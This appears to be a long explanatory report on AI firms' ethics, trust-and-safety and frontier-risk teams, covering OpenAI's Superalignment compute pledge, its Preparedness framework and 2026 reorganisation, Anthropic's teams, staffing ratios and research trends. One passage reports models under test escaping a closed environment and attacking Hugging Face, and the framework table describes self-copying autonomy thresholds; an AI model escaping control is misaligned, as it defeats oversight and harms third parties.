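OpenAI pledged "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites a member of the team or someone close to it as saying that nobody ever explained how to calculate this. It could mean 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest at the end. The wording had also weakened slightly by October 2023. In July OpenAI said it was "dedicating" the computing power, and in its update for the summit it said it planned to dedicate it.

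Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that OpenAI never came close to keeping the promise. Superalignment received a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which the company revised every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

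Four people who worked on the team or closely with it said it got between 1% and 2% of the company's computing power, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted at length in thezvi's *OpenAI #16*. One researcher added that most of this was on the oldest machines, with the worst chips. When Leike complained about the shortfall, Murati reportedly replied that the commitment had never been realistic.

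These percentages are not directly comparable. The pledge was a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by June 2023, while the New Yorker's figure seems to be a share of the company's later total. If that total had tripled in the meantime, 1% to 2% of it would equal 3% to 6% of the old one. OpenAI would then have been roughly on schedule, if the pledge is read as 5% a year.

Murati's reported answer suggests that OpenAI's managers did not have the lenient reading in mind, since she could otherwise have told Leike that the rest was still to come. In any case, OpenAI closed the team after ten months, so it could not have provided the rest later.

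In November 2023 OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, then had to take him back when the staff rebelled. Five of Kahn's sources said the team's access to chips got worse after this, because Sutskever stopped working at the company and nobody else on the team had the standing to argue for its share, but another said the team had been short of chips from the beginning. All of the sources spoke anonymously, and they had reason to, since OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let it take back the equity of former employees who criticized it. Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's equity and would change the paperwork.

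Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that the team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them within the company.

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and set out a different approach, which put much more weight on rigorous testing of the models then in development than on theories about how to make later ones safe. This position is scientifically respectable and moved OpenAI's emphasis towards nearer dangers, but it does not address Leike's complaint, which was about products. The team's researchers also believed the company kept its best hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

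Many of the specialists left. Fortune (2024) named eight more researchers who had left by late August, including John Schulman, another OpenAI founder. Leike joined Anthropic.

### How Preparedness worked in 2023

OpenAI's Superalignment team worked on systems that did not yet exist, while its Preparedness team, announced in October 2023, tested OpenAI's existing and forthcoming models. That December, Aleksander Mądry, the first head of Preparedness, told the Senate forum that he wanted to replace hypothetical scenarios with measurements.

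OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published twelve days later, defined a catastrophic risk as one that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, or severely harm or kill many people. Under the framework, the team scored each model in four categories as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or lower.

| Category | Medium | High |
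|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes skilled attackers much more productive, for example by doubling their speed on key tasks | Finds and develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets without human help |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Gives experts meaningful help in creating a known threat | Lets someone with basic training create a threat, or an expert develop a new one |
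| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches someone able to change opinion across a whole country |
| Model autonomy | Completes varied chains of actions and acquires resources, such as server space | Does open-ended research tasks that are a significant step towards improving itself |

At the critical level, a model might enable anyone to make a known weapon, or it might survive and copy itself in the outside world with little instruction.

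Testers scored each model in every category twice, before and after safeguards. For the first score, they used the most dangerous version they could make, including versions trained specifically for the misuse being tested. For the second, they repeated the tests with the safeguards in place and again tried to find the worst case. OpenAI promised to repeat the tests whenever a model's effective computing power (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) more than doubled.

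Three rules followed from the scores:

- If a model scored high or above before safeguards, OpenAI had to tighten security so that nobody could steal it.
- It could release a model only if every score after safeguards was medium or lower.
- It could develop a model further only if every score after safeguards was high or lower, although work to make the model safer could continue.

In the framework's hypothetical example, a newly trained model scores high for persuasion, so OpenAI cannot release it. The company protects the model against theft, particularly by foreign disinformation groups, and adds safeguards. The model then scores medium on new tests, an outside auditor confirms the result, and OpenAI releases it.

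These rules were much stronger than anything Microsoft's ethics team had when it wrote its memo on Bing Image Creator, but Preparedness could not enforce them. It reported monthly to a Safety Advisory Group, which made recommendations to Altman or someone he designated. That person made the decisions and could do so without the group. Only the board could reverse them, and the framework appeared a month after the previous board had tried and failed to remove Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked at OpenAI at the time, later testified about concern that the new directors lacked their predecessors' experience with safety, according to Piedmont Exedra, a Californian news site.

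Under an earlier procedure, a joint Deployment Safety Board run by OpenAI and Microsoft had to approve the release of any model above a certain level of ability. This procedure had already failed once when, according to the New Yorker article, Microsoft released an early version of ChatGPT in India without completing a required safety review. The article also says that Altman did not mention this to OpenAI's board during many hours of briefing.

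Persuasion was the category closest to the work of a trust and safety team. Even its medium level covered biased journalism, ordinary scams and targeted phishing. OpenAI said that about 70% of the entrants in the team's public contest to identify overlooked dangers wrote about persuasion, including online radicalization and political influence. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework and handled it under the company's ordinary usage rules, so Preparedness became more purely a frontier-risk team than it had been at the start.

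### Changes of leader and two smaller teams

Mądry led Preparedness for about nine months. Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman* that OpenAI moved him to another research job in July 2024. By April 2025, Sandhini Agarwal was leading the Safety Advisory Group, and an OpenAI spokesperson said she ran all the governance work, including judging which safeguards a model needed.

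AGI Readiness, the advisory team that ended when Miles Brundage left in October 2024, did less technical work. Campbell testified that members could look for other posts at OpenAI, but she saw none that would let her do the work she wanted, and left. A firm can thus lose specialists through transfers even when it dismisses nobody. Meta's Responsible Innovation staff had a similar experience in 2022.

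A month before AGI Readiness ended, Altman announced a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote the company's aim of making artificial general intelligence benefit everyone. OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year and a half later, in early 2026, and moved its seven members elsewhere, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became "chief futurist" and has since left.

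| OpenAI team | Began | Known size | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | July 2023 | About 25 when it closed | May 2024 |
| Preparedness | October 2023 | Not published | Disputed (July 2026) |
| AGI Readiness | Unclear | Not published | October 2024 |
| Mission alignment | September 2024 | 7 when it closed | Early 2026 |

Superalignment was the only one of the four teams publicly promised resources. All four were probably small compared with a large platform's trust and safety department. Kolter testified that other teams had taken over some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. This is plausible, but "some" could mean a little of the research or most of it.

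### Anthropic's two kinds of team

Dario and Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2020 and founded Anthropic. Because the company was founded after the scandals of 2016 to 2018, it had no ethics staff dating from that period. It built up teams for present harms and teams for catastrophic risk at about the same time.

The Frontier Red Team grew out of the tests with biosecurity experts that Anthropic described in July 2023. In September Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which gave such tests a formal purpose. The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels, loosely modelled on the safety levels laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the time, which showed early signs of dangerous abilities but offered little more practical help than a search engine. Level 3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse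 or could act on their own to a limited extent. Each higher level required stronger safeguards, and under the 2023 version Anthropic was to pause training if a model's abilities called for safeguards that were not yet in place.

OpenAI's own framework, published three months later, acknowledged responsible scaling policies but avoided the name. OpenAI said that a better algorithm can make a model much more capable without any increase in scale. The two documents are more alike than this objection suggests, because Anthropic measured effective computing power, which counts gains from better algorithms, and promised new tests at every fourfold increase.

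In May 2025 Anthropic applied the policy's Level 3 safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model gave dangerous help with weapons. That decision depended on tests run by the red team, so the policy gave the team a secure place in the release process.

Anthropic's Societal Impacts team studies how models affect the people who use them or are subject to their decisions. In December 2023 it published a study of discrimination in which the company's Claude 2 model made 70 kinds of decision, such as whether to approve a loan, about people of varying age, sex and race. In some cases the model's answers changed with these details, and adding simple instructions to the prompt greatly reduced the effect. Twitter's ethics team had done similar work on photo cropping. A separate trust and safety team enforces Anthropic's rules on what customers may do with its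 models.

Fortune reported that Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had about 15 researchers in September 2025, and The Verge counted nine people on its Societal Impacts team that December, in a company of more than 2,000. In March 2026 Anthropic brought the two teams and its economists together in a new Anthropic Institute.

A firm growing this fast can expand its work on both catastrophic risk and bias without moving resources from one to the other. It could still favour one of them in its hiring, and two headcounts from late 2025 are not enough to rule that out. But Anthropic at least shows that a laboratory worried about catastrophe can also take an interest in bias.

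### The dispute over Preparedness in 2026

In July 2026 Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving. Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* says that Saachi Jain took over as interim head and that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, whose new post covers both research and safety. The Next Web reported that Mark Chen, who runs research at OpenAI, told employees that safety work should be part of developing frontier models and have an earlier, more direct role in launch decisions. Microsoft had given much the same defense for ending its ethics team three years earlier.

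On 17 August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its subjects, with different people responsible for biological risk and cybersecurity. Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had hired from Anthropic to lead Preparedness, would now concentrate on AI that can improve itself, according to *OpenAI disuelve al equipo que evaluaba los riesgos catastróficos de su IA* (Miranda, 2026). The newspaper linked the change to a wider effort to simplify the company before selling shares to the public. Altman had asked employees to cut back on side projects and focus on the main ChatGPT business.

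OpenAI denied the central claim the next day. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told Constantin (2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). The spokesperson said the company had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report. Constantin, who had not asked OpenAI for comment before publishing, points out that both sides agree the work was divided among senior staff.

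The two sides agree on most of the facts, and nobody appears to have lost a job. They disagree about whether several leaders with separate subjects and a shared boss still make up a team. If Miranda is right about Scandinaro, the person who used to lead all of Preparedness now has one of its three subjects. The spokesperson named nobody below Jain who covers all three. This favours the Financial Times's description, though OpenAI may have kept the team's name, meetings and procedures.

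Someone needs to look at the risk categories together, because the 2023 framework warned that they were likely to interact. For example, a model with moderate skill at hacking is more worrying if it can also act on its own for days. Jain can do this, but she is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work. On the other hand, a biologist who sits with the people building the safeguards may get problems fixed sooner.

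The timing attracted attention because OpenAI had just disclosed a serious failure in which models it was testing escaped from a closed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Calcalist's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks* places the decision only days after the disclosure. The failure might have prompted the decision, but there is no evidence that it did, and neither OpenAI's reply nor the published accounts of the Financial Times story give it as the reason.

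### People who worked in both fields

OpenAI lost its only full-time ethicist, the political theorist Chloé Bakalar, in the same weeks. She had joined Facebook's Responsible AI team in May 2019, according to *硅谷大厂又不需要伦理学家了* (波波夫, 2026), an essay from Tencent's research institute. She spent six years at the company, where she created its AI ethics programme and applied it to Facebook and Instagram. She moved to OpenAI in August 2025 and left at the end of July 2026. Her work there covered ethical methods for developing models, how people interact with AI, and the debate about machine consciousness, according to *OpenAI伦理主管Chloé Bakalar悄然离职，在岗不到一年* (凤凰网, 2026), which cites the Financial Times.

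OpenAI thanked Bakalar and said that no single person or team was responsible for AI ethics there, because several research teams dealt with it while building models. It had not named a replacement when *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (Kanchwala, 2026) described her departure. The Tencent essay attributes both of her moves to commercial pressure and says that she left Meta because the break-up of its Responsible AI team had reduced ethical review to a formality. That explanation fits the dates poorly, since she stayed for well over a year after Meta split up the team in November 2023. The essay is more persuasive in arguing that one ethicist without staff or formal powers can do little to slow a launch.

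Joaquin Quiñonero Candela moved further into catastrophic-risk work. He led Responsible AI at Facebook when Bakalar arrived, later worked on AI at LinkedIn, and then joined OpenAI, where he became head of Preparedness after Mądry. OpenAI evidently thought his years of measuring how Facebook's algorithms affected users qualified him to oversee tests for weapons and cyberattack risks. He gave up that post in 2025 and later ran the company's recruiting.

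Todor Markov is a less prominent example. He appeared with Willner as an applied safety researcher on a 2023 podcast about OpenAI's trust and safety work, according to Integrity Institute's *What Does the Trust & Safety Team at OpenAI do?*. A year later, Fortune listed him among the departing researchers who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence.

These careers support the view of DeepMind's Anca Dragan that the two kinds of work have much in common, but they are poor evidence that companies reallocated staff from one to the other. Quiñonero Candela and Bakalar both changed employers years after the first cuts, so Meta did not move either of them from one kind of team to the other.

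The departures from OpenAI also came from both fields. Andrea Vallone, who led its safety research on mental health, left about a year after Brundage, according to Gizmodo. Bakalar, Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal left within a short time of each other in the summer of 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Heidecke's job had covered both model alignment and the tests for dangerous capabilities, and Agarwal had led several of the company's safety teams.

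## What the staffing figures add up to

Microsoft, Twitter, Twitch, Meta and Google broke up responsible-AI teams whose peak sizes totaled about 150 people. Most of those people stayed with their employers, at least at first. The table lists these cases alongside the trust and safety changes for which any figure exists, and its last column refers to the time of the change.

| Firm | Team | Size before | Size after | Left the firm | Transferred | Frontier-risk team in the same firm |
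|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Ethics and Society, 2020 to March 2023 | About 30 | 0 | 7 | Most of the other 23 | None known |
| Twitter | Ethical-AI team, November 2022 | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 | None |
| Twitter | Trust and safety, October 2022 to May 2023 | Unknown | 70% of earlier size | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Twitch | Ethical-AI team, March 2023 | A "handful" | 0 | All | 0 | None |
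| Meta | Responsible Innovation, September 2022 | About 24 | 0 | Unknown | Most | None known |
| Meta | Responsible AI, 2023 | Nearly 40 | 0 | Unknown, perhaps 15 | About 25 | None known |
| Google | Responsible Innovation, January 2024 | About 30 | About 3 | At least 2 | About 27 | Yes, 30 to 50 people by mid-2024 |
| Google | Trust and safety group, early 2024 | About 250 | More than 240 | Fewer than 10 | Unknown | Yes |
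| Google | Responsible AI teams in Google Research, April 2024 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | All, to DeepMind | Yes |
| OpenAI | Trust and safety division, December 2023 | Unknown | 0 | Unknown | Unknown | Yes, two |

The responsible-AI teams at Microsoft, Twitter and Twitch had about 30 known departures, and Meta's may have had another 15. There were roughly 95 transfers at Microsoft, Meta and Google, two to three times the number of departures.

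### Where the frontier-risk teams grew

Most of the documented growth in frontier-risk staff happened at firms that had no ethics department to cut. OpenAI's Superalignment team had about 25 members when it closed, and Anthropic's Frontier Red Team had about 15 in September 2025. Nearly all the known departures from ethics teams were at Microsoft, Twitter, Twitch and Meta, which had no frontier-risk team to expand. Microsoft funded some of OpenAI's work as an investor, but the seven ethics salaries it cut were very small compared with the $11 billion it invested.

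Google is the exception. DeepMind's AGI safety team gained 14 to 24 people between the start of 2023 and the middle of 2024, or between a quarter and three-eighths of the quantified growth. Google's true share may be higher, because Superalignment took in researchers who already worked at OpenAI and the Anthropic figure dates from after the period.

Even so, nobody is known to have joined DeepMind's team from Google's older ethics teams. The most important unknown is the size of the Responsible AI teams that Google moved to DeepMind in April 2024. If they had 50 people and ten switched to AGI safety, those ten would account for most of that team's growth in early 2024. If none switched, Google would look much like the other firms.

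OpenAI is a weaker exception because figures are missing for both sides of the comparison. In early 2023, according to Nelson, OpenAI spokesperson Hannah Wong said the company was still growing its policy research, alignment, and trust and safety teams. OpenAI may therefore have had more trust and safety staff in December, when it broke up the division, than in the spring.

### Cut rates compared with the whole workforce

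A company that lays off thousands of people will probably lay off some ethicists among them. To see whether it hit them harder than everyone else, divide the share of the team that it cut by the share of the whole workforce that it cut:

cut-rate ratio = share of team cut ÷ share of workforce cut

A ratio of 1 means that the team lost people at the company's average rate, and a ratio above 1 means that it lost them faster.

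Whether Microsoft cut responsible-AI staff more or less heavily than its overall workforce depends on which group the layoffs are measured against. Its layoffs of early 2023 covered 10,000 of its roughly 221,000 employees, or 4.5%. It laid off all seven remaining members of its Ethics and Society team, a rate about 22 times the company-wide one. But Platformer put the team at roughly 30 people in 2020, and seven layoffs are 23% of that, or about 5 times the company-wide rate. Microsoft counted nearly 350 people working on responsible AI in May 2023, and seven is 2% of that larger group, or about 0.4 times the company-wide rate.

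The figure of 0.4 is the least reliable of the three. Microsoft may have laid off other people who worked on responsible AI, and nine more would bring the ratio up to 1. The numbers behind it also come from different dates. The workforce figure is from June 2022, the company announced the layoffs in January 2023, and its count of 350 came after the team was gone.

Whether Google cut its trust and safety group more heavily than its overall workforce depends on which company layoffs are used for comparison. Google cut fewer than 10 of the group's roughly 250 people, or less than 4%, according to ITPro Today's *Google Trims Jobs in Trust and Safety While Others Work 'Around the Clock'* (2024), a reprint of a Bloomberg story. In January 2024 Google had cut about 1,000 jobs in hardware and augmented reality and then a few hundred in advertising sales, according to Tech.co's *Google Follows Last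 Week's Layoffs with Even More Layoffs* (2024). Those cuts were about 0.7% of roughly 182,000 employees, so the group's rate was up to 5 times as high. The group's rate was at most 0.6 times that of the January 2023 layoffs, when Google cut 12,000 jobs, about 6% of its workforce.

Neither comparison is satisfactory. The January 2024 total is incomplete because Google kept reorganizing through February, and the number of jobs the group itself lost in 2023 is unknown. Google also told Bloomberg that the change would eventually let it add trust and safety jobs.

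At Twitter the result depends on which staff one counts. The ethics team lost everyone when the company laid off half its employees, so its ratio was 2. For trust and safety, the figures X gave Australia's eSafety Commissioner cover a period ending on 31 May 2023, according to the regulator's *Basic Online Safety Expectations* (2024). The estimates of Twitter's total losses closest to that date are two-thirds by February and three-quarters by the end of March.

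| Staff | Share of group cut | Share of workforce cut | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: last seven in Ethics and Society | 100% | 4.5% | 22 |
| Microsoft: Ethics and Society at its 2020 size | 23% | 4.5% | 5 |
| Microsoft: everyone working on responsible AI | 2% | 4.5% | 0.4 |
| Google: trust and safety, against January 2024 layoffs | Under 4% | 0.7% | Up to 5 |
| Google: trust and safety, against January 2023 layoffs | Under 4% | 6% | Up to 0.6 |
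| Twitter: ethical-AI team | 100% | 50% | 2 |
| Twitter: trust and safety engineers | 80% | 67% to 75% | 1.1 to 1.2 |
| Twitter: all trust and safety | 30% | 67% to 75% | 0.4 to 0.45 |
| Twitch: ethical-AI team | 100% | 16% | 6 |
| Twitch: abuse monitoring | 15% | 16% | 0.9 |

The ratio is well above 1 for all the small ethics teams. For the larger groups it is mostly near 1 or below, except for Google's when calculated from the 2024 layoffs. At Twitter, trust and safety staff seem to have at least doubled as a share of the company, because 70% of them remained when only a quarter to a third of all employees did.

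One weakness of the ratio is that its maximum varies by firm. A company that dismisses half its staff cannot score above 2 for any team, while Microsoft could score 22. Twitter's ethics team reached Twitter's maximum, so its low score doesn't mean that Twitter cut the team less severely than Microsoft cut its own.

The choice of cases also raises the scores. Reporters wrote about these teams because the companies had closed them, and a closed team always scores the maximum if it lost its members through layoffs. An ethics team that lost no one in the same layoffs got no press coverage. A fair test would need a list of all such teams drawn up before the cuts began, and no such list seems to exist.

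### Dozens among tens of thousands

The widest survey of the cuts from that time is a March 2023 Financial Times article, reposted by Creatori di Futuro. It reported that Microsoft, Meta, Google, Amazon and Twitter had all cut responsible-AI staff, and that the number affected was "in the dozens", a small fraction of the tens of thousands of technology workers who had lost their jobs. Bove puts job losses across the whole technology sector since the start of 2022 at more than 300,000.

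The newspaper's figure of "dozens" includes people who were not laid off. It appears to count the 20 or so members of Meta's Responsible Innovation team, most of whom moved to other work. It also includes an unspecified number at Google, whose spokesperson told Bove that the claims were inaccurate and that the company was still investing in these teams.

Small teams would normally account for a small fraction of layoffs, so the survey alone cannot show that the firms spared or targeted them. At Microsoft, the 350 people who worked on responsible AI were about 0.16% of the workforce, and the 129 who did so full time were about 0.06%. The five firms' general layoffs came to roughly 57,000, counting, for Amazon, only the round that included Twitch. As a rough estimate, if all five had employed responsible-AI staff in Microsoft's proportions, cutting all staff at the same rate would have removed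 between 30 and 90 of them.

"Dozens" fits that range. It seems likely that Microsoft's programme was unusually large. If so, the estimate favours the firms, because proportionate cuts elsewhere would have removed fewer people than estimated. On these figures, the responsible-AI cuts were either about proportionate or somewhat heavier.

Even cuts in line with the average left responsible-AI teams with fewer people while the firms were putting chatbots in front of millions. Andrew Strait, a former ethics researcher at DeepMind, told the Financial Times that the number of people being let go was shocking at a time when companies arguably needed more of these teams than ever.

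### What a headcount leaves out

Headcounts weight every job equally. Only two members of Google's Responsible Innovation team, about 7%, are known to have left the company, but one was the team's founder, Jen Gennai.

The staffing figures also don't show how much authority a team has. A firm could replace 30 advisers with 15 reviewers who can impose requirements, as Microsoft's Sensitive Uses staff can, and end up with stronger oversight. The number of launches a team delayed or changed would be a better measure than its size, but none of these firms is known to publish that number.

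Job titles make comparisons between firms unreliable. Microsoft's total of 400 includes salespeople with part-time duties, and OpenAI's 200 includes researchers on catastrophic risk, so we can't use the ratio of the two to judge which company takes present harms more seriously.

Contractors cause the biggest distortions, as the totals that platforms gave the US Senate in January 2024 show. At a hearing on child sexual exploitation, senators asked five chief executives how many people worked on trust and safety. NBC News (2024) reported the answers:

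| Platform | Trust and safety staff |
|---|---|
| Meta | 40,000 |
| TikTok | 40,000 |
| X | 2,300 |
| Snap | 2,000 |
| Discord | "Hundreds" |

Musk's layoffs had left Twitter with roughly 1,800 to 2,500 employees in all, about as many as the trust and safety staff X reported in its answer. Unless X had rehired on a large scale, most of those staff must have been contractors.

A European filing supports this. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish the number of people moderating content in each official EU language every six months. X's first report, in autumn 2023, listed 2,294 moderators in total, and its chief executive probably rounded that number for the senators. If so, the Senate figure covers moderators and excludes the engineers and policy staff, whom X had cut most deeply. The filings should make later cuts easier to follow, but they began after Musk's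 layoffs, so they provide no earlier figure for comparison.

In written answers to the committee, TikTok (2024) said it had more than 40,000 trust and safety professionals and expected to spend more than $2 billion on the work that year. That is about $50,000 a person, which has to cover software and offices as well as wages, so few of the 40,000 can have been highly paid engineers in California.

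Meta's known trust and safety cuts, a little over 300 jobs, are less than 1% of its total of 40,000. That percentage understates the possible effect of the cuts, because Meta could lose a whole specialty, such as its misinformation researchers, without visibly changing the total. *Google cuts part of team that vets police requests for user data* (Anchorage Daily News, June 2024) described shrinking trust-and-safety and compliance teams as a general trend across large technology companies. The Senate totals cover only one date, so they can't show whether teams were shrinking.

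### Job advertisements and research papers

Job advertisements might show which teams firms were trying to build. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, linked AI job postings to hand-collected data on the responsible-AI principles of more than 8,700 firms. They argue that competition for AI scientists, who tend to favour responsible practices, pushes firms to adopt such principles. But the study measures whether firms adopt principles, and a firm can keep its principles after closing the team that helped designers apply them, as Microsoft did.

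Published research is a more direct measure of work than staffing figures. In *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024) examined firms that held at least one US AI patent. They trained a classifier to identify papers on the ethical, social and legal sides of AI, and found that nearly 90% of the firms had published none. Among firms that published any AI research, only 11.2% did substantive work on the subject.

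In a January 2026 revision, Ahmed and colleagues report that 34.5% of the 519 firms with AI publications had done some responsible-AI research. This more favorable figure is compatible with the earlier version. It represents about 179 firms, or 10% of the 1,771 firms with patents, so the other 90% had done none. The 11.2% figure is based on a stricter standard than a single paper.

The data run from 2010 to 2022 and end before most of the cuts, but they are useful as a baseline. Google and Microsoft published responsible-AI research at rates comparable to elite universities. Of the 50 most-cited papers from the field's three leading conferences between 2018 and 2022, Google had authors on ten and Microsoft on nine. Both firms are among the best known for breaking up ethics teams, and they had more research capacity to cut than most companies ever built.

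The best source for the years of the cuts is *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* by Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025). They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six American universities. They used a language model to help identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort these by subject. When a paper had authors from several institutions, they credited each institution in proportion to its number of authors.

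They found that companies were increasingly concentrating their research on alignment and on testing models before release, and paying less attention to bias. Only 4% of the companies' papers covered high-risk subjects such as medicine, finance, persuasion and misinformation, compared with 6% of the universities' papers. On misinformation, the companies had produced the equivalent of eight papers and the universities 53.

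This is the strongest quantitative evidence that work on present harms lost ground inside the companies that build advanced models. But Strauss and colleagues go too far in concluding that only academics now pay attention to ethics and bias. Anthropic published its study of discrimination in December 2023, and Microsoft reported that its researchers built a dataset that year to measure stereotypes about gender and sexuality.

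More alignment research also does not necessarily mean more work on catastrophic risk, since the same methods make a chatbot follow instructions and therefore sell better. Papers are an imperfect record of effort. Google DeepMind published noticeably less in 2024 than in 2023, perhaps to keep its findings from competitors, and the hundreds of product reviews that Google and Microsoft carry out each year produce no papers.

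Research on AI ethics continued in the wider field. *Whose Safety?* (2026) identified 4,226 papers on AI ethics and 2,182 on AI safety from 2020 to 2025, though its sample included three conferences devoted to ethics and did not separate companies from universities. Almost 94% of the safety papers relied on automated measurements, about 1% studied people, and 0.4% audited a system. This helps explain why so few people are known to have moved from one kind of team to the other, since specialists in interviewing users or auditing products would have found few safety projects that needed their skills.

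## Whether present-harm work was deliberately put second

Staffing figures show how companies staffed their teams, but not why. Many critics of the AI industry say that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from the harms AI already causes, but far fewer say that companies broke up their ethics teams to work on catastrophic risks instead.

### What the critics have claimed

Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired in 2020, has spoken most directly about the cuts. In early 2023 she told the Washington Post that technology companies seemed to be in a race and to regard "anybody who's doing anything else" as useless, according to Nelson. Gebru called their ethics teams "window dressing" that companies drop when the teams become inconvenient or money is short. That May, Fortune (2023) reported that she compared the AI boom to a gold rush and said companies will not regulate themselves without outside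 pressure. She explains the cuts by competition and profit, and neither explanation involves frontier-risk teams.

Gebru's objection to talk of catastrophe concerns public debate. The March 2023 letter asking for a pause in advanced AI work, which Elon Musk signed, cited a paper by Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The four replied that they agreed with some of its recommendations, such as watermarking synthetic media. But they accused the letter of "fearmongering and AI hype" that steered discussion towards imaginary digital minds, according to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. The summary in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* calls the harms of AI "real and present" and asks regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour.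 (DAIR is the research institute that Gebru founded.)

Bender and Alex Hanna, DAIR's director of research, developed the argument in *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, published in Scientific American. They list wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography and wage theft among the existing harms, and accuse corporate laboratories of using pseudoscientific reports to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios. Their article does not discuss the companies' ethics teams.

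Nature's June 2023 editorial was also about public discussion. It concluded that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive", as quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply to the editorial.

Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, came closer to the subject of staffing in an interview with Fast Company. She was disappointed that Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in May 2023 to warn about the technology, "didn't really show up" when Gebru, Mitchell and others took risks to challenge their employers. She raised a fair question about whose warnings receive support, but it does not concern how Google divided its staff.

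Two other critics have made parts of the claim that present-harm work was deprioritized. Rumman Chowdhury, the former head of Twitter's ethics team, blamed the cuts on short-term thinking about costs and separately told the Post that a focus on future questions may distract from present problems. In October 2023 Joy Buolamwini, founder of the Algorithmic Justice League, said that ranking hypothetical harms above existing ones "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". She was not referring specifically to resources inside companies.

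Together, these critics' remarks amount to a stronger claim than any single remark. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* adds that institutions have limited attention and that people take cues from one another about where to direct it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. If executives then hired people to work on that risk while they or their competitors closed ethics teams, they could have put present harms second without being hostile to the people who studied those harms.

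The argument has had less scrutiny than its prominence would suggest. Swoboda and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that scepticism about existential risk has received extensive media coverage but little rigorous study.

Some researchers reject the idea that the two kinds of risk compete. VentureBeat quotes Alondra Nelson, a former Biden administration official, as saying that her working group considered both present harms and uncertain future hazards urgent. Brauner and Chan argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that work on current problems could help prevent extinction. They may well be right about the research, but a company can still fund one kind of work and neglect the other.

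### Five explanations for the cuts

Each of the main explanations predicts something different about who leaves, where the others go and when.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Cases that fit | Cases that do not |
|---|---|---|---|
| General cost-cutting | Ethics staff lose jobs during wider layoffs, at about the average rate | Twitch's abuse monitors; partly Meta in 2022 | Meta in November 2023 and Google in 2024, which mainly transferred people |
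| Pressure to release generative AI | Firms selling generative AI move staff to product groups or weaken reviews | Microsoft; Meta in November 2023 | Twitter and Twitch |
| Embedding | Specialists keep their subject and work inside product teams | Many of Microsoft's and Meta's transfers | Twitter and Twitch; Google's move to trust and safety |
| New owner or political attack on moderation | Teams close soon after control changes, and the platform's rules loosen | Twitter | Microsoft, Meta, Google and Twitch |
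| Preference for catastrophic risk | The same firm moves people, money or authority to frontier-risk work | Possibly Google and OpenAI | Twitter, Twitch, Microsoft and Meta |

Cost-cutting explains why companies laid people off, but not why they chose ethics staff. The small ethics teams lost people at several times the company-wide rate, though a count of closed teams always exaggerates the difference. According to Bove, companies treated ethics research as superfluous and cut it early. Michael Bennett of Northeastern University suggested to TechTarget that Meta's team may have needed to contribute more to revenue. A team that does not make money, and sometimes delays products that do, is easy to cut in a bad year. Budget cuts can therefore reflect leaders' priorities even if nobody has written them down.

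Release pressure began before ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022. By then Meta had closed Responsible Innovation, Microsoft had reduced Ethics and Society to about seven people, and Twitter had fired its ethics team. Release pressure still fits as an explanation for Microsoft's cuts, because the company already had access to OpenAI's models and was in a hurry to sell them. Meta's 2022 closure fits better with falling revenue.

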